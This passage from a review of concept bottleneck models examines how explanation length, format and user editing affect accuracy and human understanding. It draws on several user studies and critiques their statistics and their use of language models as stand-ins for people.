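| Label-free model | 58.1% / 71.1% | 61.4% / 67.6% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Discover-then-Name, larger CLIP network | 48.1% / 66.2% | 43.9% / 56.1% | 60.2% / 70.0% |

Limiting the number of concepts lowers accuracy sharply for some models and barely affects others. On birds, with a limit of five, the label-free model scores 13 points below its average, while De Santis and colleagues' model scores only half a point below its own. The number of concepts a task needs therefore depends heavily on which concepts are available. More concepts can also raise accuracy for the wrong reason, as the experiments with random words showed.

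Accuracy also depends on how the length of an explanation is measured. When De Santis and colleagues limited their own model to five non-zero weights per class instead of five contributing concepts, accuracy on skin lesions fell from 72.8% to 69.4%. With only seven lesion types, the stricter limit left the model with 29 concepts in total instead of 47. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, accuracy differed by only one point.

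Shortening a model's explanations after training is different from training it to need few concepts. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested a label-free model trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs and already limited to five concepts per class. Keeping only the highest concept scores for each image lowered its accuracy from 39.7% to 25.0%, because the model still relied on the lower scores. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) found that an ordinary network performed poorly when reduced to about 30 non-zero weights per class, while some bottleneck models, including the label-free one, reached good accuracy at that sparsity.

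A fixed number of concepts may be the wrong target if some images are harder than others. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number vary. It starts with an ordinary classifier, which serves as a teacher, and a large pool of concepts from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, it fits the teacher's outputs with the concepts chosen so far and finds the inputs where the fit is worst. It then looks for concepts in the parts of those inputs that the teacher uses but the current model ignores, and adds the one that best accounts for the remaining error.

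The final model uses the concepts in the order in which they were chosen. Each training step sets every concept after a random cut-off to zero, so the model learns to predict whether it has the first three concepts or the first thirty. For a new image, the model adds concepts one at a time until its confidence in a class passes a threshold.

On six image and two text collections, this approach came close to the teacher's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as comparable models. The image tasks had between 7 and 102 classes, far fewer than ImageNet. One obvious weakness of the stopping rule is that a model that is confident and wrong will stop early and give a short explanation for its mistake. But with only a few dozen concepts in total, a person can check every name, as Stammer and colleagues recommend.

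### Which kinds of length slow readers down

None of these methods measure the effort of an actual reader. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured that effort using rules about aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The rules determined which meals or medicines to recommend, depending on conditions such as the weather or the alien's symptoms. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, verify one, or judge whether it would still be right if one condition changed.

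Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and varied one kind of complexity at a time. The table shows how many more seconds people who answered correctly took with each addition.

| Addition to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One newly defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

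A newly defined concept is a term for a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "stormy" for "rainy and windy". New concepts slowed readers the most, and did so in both settings. Longer conclusions and extra lines had clearly significant effects in only one setting, and repetition had a clearly significant effect in neither. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier report on these experiments, described extra lines as the biggest cause of delay, so the ranking is not firmly settled.

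Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a recurring combination had its own name than when the rules spelled it out each time. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. A familiar concept such as "bed" needs no definition, so we can learn little about the bedroom rule from this result. It is more of a concern for methods that discover concepts and give them unfamiliar names, since a reader has to learn each name before using it.

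The type of question affected response time more than the number of lines did. Going from two lines to ten added about 8 or 9 seconds, while asking what would happen after a change, rather than for a prediction, added 14 to 21 seconds in the same experiments. Questions about changes also led to more mistakes, but none of the kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed only the 367 of 900 recruits who had done well enough on practice questions. Hurried or less careful readers might well make more mistakes with longer rules.

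### The appeal to working memory

Researchers often justify a limit on length with the psychologist George Miller's 1956 finding that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Barbiero and colleagues mark a complexity of about 9 as the most that laypeople can handle. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* cites a limit of 5 to 9, and Koriche and colleagues write that people can process only four or five interacting variables at once.

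These findings favor short explanations, but they don't establish a maximum length. Miller's limit concerns what people can hold in mind, while readers can look at an explanation again. An item can also be a group of smaller items. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. The 50-term rule for even digits is easy to grasp for a similar reason.

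Lage and colleagues also cite Miller, but argue that only experiments can determine how long an explanation may be. Their participants worked with up to ten lines of rules and showed no sudden loss of accuracy at seven or nine. In one earlier study they review, people found it harder to predict the output of a house-price model when its explanation was longer, but in others, larger models were sometimes easier to understand.

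## Do these explanations help people?

Participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments followed rules about aliens rather than trying to understand a neural network or make decisions with its help. Researchers have mostly used two tasks to measure how useful explanations are. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and try to predict the model's output. In a decision study, people see the model's output, with or without an explanation, and give their own answer, which researchers compare with the correct one.

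Predicting a model's output and making good decisions with its help are different tasks, and people can do well at one and badly at the other. Someone who always follows a scene classifier that is right 95% of the time will label scenes well without understanding the classifier. Someone who has learned that it calls any room with a bed a bedroom can predict that it will call a hospital ward a bedroom, and knows to overrule it there.

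Many tests of concept methods don't measure whether the explanations help people. Participants in the ACDTE test picked the concept that seemed to contribute most to a prediction, and FaCT's volunteers rated how interpretable its concepts were.

### A tree against a list of weights

Trees and weighted sums can use the same concepts, so researchers can test which format people understand better. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, compared the two formats for a network that identifies bird species. They extracted the concepts with ICE, which lists each species' concepts separately. Each concept has a weight and five example photographs. Their alternative, TreeICE, fits a decision tree to the network's predictions. Each question in the tree is whether the new bird is similar to five photographs of a concept.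 In one tree, the first concept was a yellow body, and a photograph of a Canada warbler followed the "similar" branch.

The tree imitated the network less well than the weighted sum did. Averaged over tasks with 4 to 14 species and 5 to 30 concepts, its fidelity was 78.7%, compared with 88.9%. The weighted sum had an advantage because it took its weights directly from the network, while the tree had to learn from examples. But with only five concepts, the weighted sum's fidelity fell to 20% or less in the worst cases, while the tree's stayed above 50%.

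Mutahar and Miller then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and showed each person one of the two formats. After three worked examples, participants looked at six photographs and predicted which of four species the network would choose for each. The tree group was right 74.7% of the time and the weights group 62.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The tree group was also more confident, with an average rating of 3.9 out of 5 against 3.3, and took about as long as the weights group.

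So people predicted the network's output better from the format that was less faithful on average. This can happen because readers may not be able to use everything in a faithful explanation. To predict an output from the weights, participants had to judge how strongly the bird showed each concept, combine those judgements with the weights, and repeat this for four species. With the tree, they only had to answer a few yes-or-no questions.

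The two pairs of numbers probably overstate the contrast. Both formats were most faithful with four species, the number participants saw, but the averages include much harder tasks. The tree also showed all the concepts in one diagram, while people had to go through the weights one species at a time. A better layout for the weights might have closed some of the gap. Mutahar and Miller chose four species because a trial run showed that fewer were too easy and more were quite hard, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with a tree for 200 species.

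It is also unclear how much participants learned about the network. On average, the network identified about 98% of the birds correctly, so recognising the bird was almost the same as predicting the network's answer. Participants could have scored well by matching the new photograph to the example photographs. They also saw the whole tree or the full lists of weights, which describe the network's general behaviour, rather than an explanation of one prediction.

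The statistical evidence is fairly thin. Mutahar and Miller received 102 responses and excluded 32 that were incomplete or took less than ten minutes, leaving 35 people per group. Each group lost 16, so the tree doesn't seem to have made people more likely to quit, but a different time limit could have changed the result. The p-value was 0.02 on a test only for an advantage of the tree. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

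A pilot study with eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning, had a similar result. It compared LIME's weights with a surrogate tree that explained several classes at once. Participants looked at an image containing, for example, a cat, a dog and a ball, and were asked how the cat's presence affected the model's confidence that there was a dog. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree, yet they all rated LIME easy or very easy to use and the tree difficult or very difficult. With only eight people, the improvement could be due to chance, but the ratings are a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask people whether an explanation is clear.

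### Concepts against example photographs

A list of concepts should also help people more than a simpler explanation does. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared weighted sums of 8, 16 and 32 concepts with an explanation that showed only ten photographs the model had assigned to each class. They divided 125 people among the four versions and showed each person ten images. People given concepts marked which ones were present in each image, and the interface added up the weights to score each of four scene classes. Everyone then chose the class they thought the model had predicted.

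| Explanation | Model's output predicted correctly | Concepts recognised | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 64.8% | 71.7% | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 63.2% | 61.0% | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 63.6% | 56.8% | 46.2 |
| Example photographs | 60.0% | – | 11.6 |

The second column shows what share of an image's concepts people noticed, and the times are medians. People given 32 concepts took four times as long as people given example photographs and did hardly any better. Individual scores varied so much that even the largest gap in accuracy, 4.8 points, is smaller than its likely margin of error.

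The accuracy figures for concepts are also inflated. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the weighted sum gave the model's answer when the concept labels were correct. They counted the class with the highest score as the participant's prediction, so participants didn't need to understand the weights. All the errors therefore came from people marking the wrong concepts. An explanation that sometimes disagreed with the model would have led to more errors.

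This makes the experiment a better test of whether people can find concepts in an image than of whether they can reason with them. A concept bottleneck model detects the concepts itself and shows them to the user, who then checks them. Checking may be easier than finding the concepts unaided, but a user who misses a quarter of the concepts in an image will also miss some of the model's mistakes.

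Participants also chose among five explanation lengths after seeing how often explanations of each length matched the model. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32. This limit is based on preferences, since accuracy was practically the same at all three lengths they tested. People debugging a model might accept a longer list than online workers would.

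### Second opinions

People who consult a model usually want to make a good decision, such as a correct diagnosis, rather than predict the model's output. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested whether explanations help with diagnosis. They recruited 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in skin disease. Each looked at ten photographs and decided whether each one showed malignant melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model gave a second opinion and its scores for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". The participants could change any score with a slider and see whether the model's diagnosis changed. Half of them also saw heatmaps.

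The specialists were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model on the same photographs. But every specialist was given concepts, so we can't tell from this study whether the concepts helped. The group with heatmaps scored 81.7% and the group without them scored 75.0%, but with six people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Specialists agreed with the model's diagnosis 81.8% of the time when they left the scores alone, but with its original diagnosis only 65.6% of the time when they changed a score. Furby and colleagues point out that 65.6% is close to the model's accuracy of 70%, and conclude that changing the scores helped people trust the model to the right degree. A simpler explanation is that people change scores when they already disagree with the diagnosis. Agreeing 70% of the time with a model that is right 70% of the time also doesn't show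 the right degree of trust, because a doctor could do so and still accept all of the model's mistakes.

Furby and colleagues' other study was larger, with 104 participants, mostly university staff and students. They played blackjack, a card game in which a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The model recommended a move, such as taking another card, and its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. Participants received either an accurate model, which chose the best move 98.9% of the time in testing, or a less accurate one, which did so 81.3% of the time. The table shows results for the groups that could not change the concept scores.

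| | Agreed with the model | Chose the best move |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, recommendation only | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Accurate model, with concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model, recommendation only | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Less accurate model, with concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Concepts significantly raised both agreement and accuracy (p = 0.036 and 0.042). These were again tests for an improvement only, with 13 people in each group, and neither result would be significant in a test for change in either direction. People who changed the concept scores agreed with the model even more often (86.7% compared with 77.1%), but they did not choose significantly better moves. Furby and colleagues suspect that some of them had come to trust the model too much.

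Players with the accurate model would have done best by trusting it completely. The model chose the best move 98.9% of the time, but no group of these players averaged above 91%. Many probably kept to their own way of playing, in which case an explanation could not have improved their decisions.

Participants' opinions of the explanations did not reflect any of these results. On a questionnaire about explanation quality, scored from 0 to 1, players who received only recommendations from the accurate model gave an average of 0.74. Groups that received concepts gave averages between 0.74 and 0.78.

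### Phishing emails and sparrows

The largest study of concept bottleneck models as advisers, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), analysed the answers of 705 people on two tasks. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model used six concepts, including time pressure, a request to open an attachment and a businesslike ("operational") tone. In the other, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow, and the concepts included a striped chest and a white throat.

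Participants received either no help, the model's label, the label with the concepts the model had detected, or the label with concepts they could switch on or off. Each participant judged ten items, eight of which the model got right. The table shows how often participants were right.

| | No help | Label only | Label and concepts | Label and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
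| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy significantly. On sparrows, the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people without help, and the group with only the label did not. But neither group with concepts was significantly more accurate than the label-only group on either task, so the results don't show that concepts helped more than the label alone. If concepts add something to the label, it is probably only a few percentage points.

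The clearest benefit of concepts in the study was on the emails the model misjudged, where a benefit matters most but an average over all emails can hide it. On these emails, people who saw only the model's label were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time. However, people with concepts did no better on these emails than people without any help. The label seems to have misled some people, and the concepts seem to have offset this by giving them a reason to doubt it.

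When the model was wrong about sparrows, people with fixed concepts did no better than people with only the label, and they appeared to do worse than people without help, although that difference narrowly missed significance. The gain on this task came from the photographs that the model got right, where accuracy was 74% without help, 85% with the label, and 90% with fixed concepts. So the concepts helped people reject the model's wrong answers about emails, but with sparrows they at most helped people accept its correct ones. This may be because most people have seen fraudulent emails and can tell when a concept doesn't fit, while someone who has just learned to tell two sparrows apart has little basis for disagreeing with the model.

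Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify, and when people actively use them. They base this largely on the contrast between the two tasks. Two of the researchers labelled the items independently and initially agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. But the sparrow task was also less familiar, so the study can't separate the effects of task difficulty and concept clarity. Separating them would require an unfamiliar task with vague concepts or a familiar one with clear concepts.

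The set-up probably favoured concepts in some ways. Bogani and colleagues removed senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address would have let people ignore the concepts. For the sparrows, they used only photographs that showed every relevant part of the bird. People doing these tasks at work would have the address, and would sometimes see a bird only from behind.

The sparrow study also excluded 209 of its 551 participants, 196 of them for failing attention checks. Of those 196, 130 were in the group without help. Because the checks screened that group more harshly than the others, they may have made the unaided score too high and the benefit of help look too small. Bogani and colleagues stopped assigning people at random after the first 400 to fill the depleted groups, but the results were the same for those 400 alone.

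Participants in both studies never found out whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn. Explanations might also help train people who will later work alone. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Das and colleagues in which people played two games unaided, then with concept-based explanations, then unaided again. The explanations improved their play, but each group had only 15 people.

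### When people edit the concepts

When Koh and colleagues tested corrections to concept scores, the correct values came from the data. Real users have to notice a mistake, decide to fix it and know the right value.

Many people don't edit concepts when they have the option. About a third of those who could do so in Bogani and colleagues' studies never did, and neither did 29 of the 52 blackjack players who had the option. Participants were more likely to change wrongly detected concepts than correctly detected ones. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. On emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

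Good corrections did not always improve the model's output. The skin specialists' changes mostly made the concept scores more accurate, or at least no worse, but the model's diagnoses did not improve. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model relied on different concepts from the ones the specialists thought important. Players with the accurate blackjack model mostly moved the sliders to partial values or adjusted the same concept repeatedly, apparently to see how the recommendation would change rather than to correct the concepts.

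Participants were right on 88% of the sparrow photographs for which they edited at least one concept and 79% of the others. Excluding people who never edited raised the editable group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). But this comparison is unfair because it removes the least engaged third of one group and nobody from the other. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion did not produce a comparable gain on emails, so more diligent participants can't be the whole explanation. This is some evidence, but people who choose to edit may differ from the rest in ways that matter more for an unfamiliar task like the sparrow one.

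Another possible reason editing helped only with sparrows is that correcting the email model's concepts could do little to improve its answers. The sparrow model identified 81.4% of the 59 test birds from the concepts it detected, and all of them when Bogani and colleagues gave it the correct values of all six concepts. A user who corrected its concepts could therefore correct its answer. The email model's accuracy rose only from 92.3% to 93% with correct concepts, so nearly all of its mistakes would have remained even if a user had corrected every concept, however clear the concepts were. Anyone who wants to let users edit concepts could run the same check before recruiting participants.

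Editing may also have lowered people's opinion of the model. On a seven-point scale, people who edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice, with medians of 4 versus 5 for sparrows and 3.5 versus 4 for emails. Their overall trust did not differ significantly. A lower opinion may have been justified, since the model was right on only 80% of the items, compared with 73% to 76% for unaided novices.

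### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments like these are too slow and expensive to be practical for comparing dozens of explanation methods. Bogani and colleagues recruited 952 people to compare four kinds of help on two tasks. *ConSim* (2025) therefore uses large language models instead of people for forward simulation. The language model is given the explanations and predicts what the explained model will output. Running the same test without explanations gives a baseline, and an explanation is useful if it raises the score above that baseline.

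However, a language model may be able to predict a classifier's answers without the explanation. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 film reviews into positive and negative and gets 90 right. A language model that labels every review correctly will match the classifier on those 90 without any information about the classifier. The explanation can only help with the 10 mistakes, so one that revealed half of them would raise the score only from 90% to 95%. When the score is already high without an explanation, a useless explanation and a fairly good one will get similar scores.

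Even an improvement over the baseline can be misleading, because the explanation may reveal the classifier's answer. If the explanation lists "awful acting" as the most important concept, a language model can guess that the classifier answered "negative" without learning how the classifier uses that concept. Research from September 2026 found that language-model simulators can bypass the explanations they are supposed to use. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test with deliberately wrong explanations, such as ones with the concepts' weights shuffled. If the simulator predicts the outputs just as well, it wasn't relying on the weights.

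People can take the same shortcuts, as the bird experiment with TreeICE showed, but they also have trouble with long explanations. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, participants overlooked more concepts as the list grew. A language model can process 32 concepts as easily as 8, so it might rank a long explanation above a short one that people would find more useful. Simulators may be good for discarding explanations that contain no information about the model, but a high score doesn't show that people can use the information in an explanation.

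### When the concepts shown are wrong

A "correct" explanation can be one that describes the model accurately or one that describes the input accurately, which complicates the expectation that more correct explanations are more useful. For example, if a bottleneck model wrongly detects a white throat and uses it to identify a sparrow, the explanation should report the white throat because the model used it, even though the bird doesn't have one.

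Such mistakes were common in the sparrow study. On test photographs of the two species, the model detected only 30% of the crests marked in the labels, and half of its "crested head" detections were wrong. The model could still predict the right species, because other concepts outweighed the mistake. A participant who saw the wrong concept had to decide whether to distrust only that concept or the species label as well.

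Bogani and colleagues examined how people reacted to concept errors when the label was right. With each additional error, the odds of giving the right answer fell by an estimated 28% among people who could only look at the concepts, but did not fall among people who could edit them. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), although neither trend was significant alone. The analysis was exploratory, and no photograph had more than two errors. If the pattern is real, editing is useful not only for correcting the output but also for learning that an error didn't matter, as when someone removes a false white throat and sees that the label stays the same.

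To judge this without editing, users would need the scores the model used, which recorded how strongly it had detected each concept. The interface showed only whether each concept was detected, so two photographs with the same concepts highlighted could receive different labels, as the instructions warned participants. Bogani and colleagues chose this simpler display because people might struggle to interpret a partly striped chest. Furby and colleagues had shown scores on sliders, which left users to work out what a score of 0.6 meant for a yes-or-no concept.
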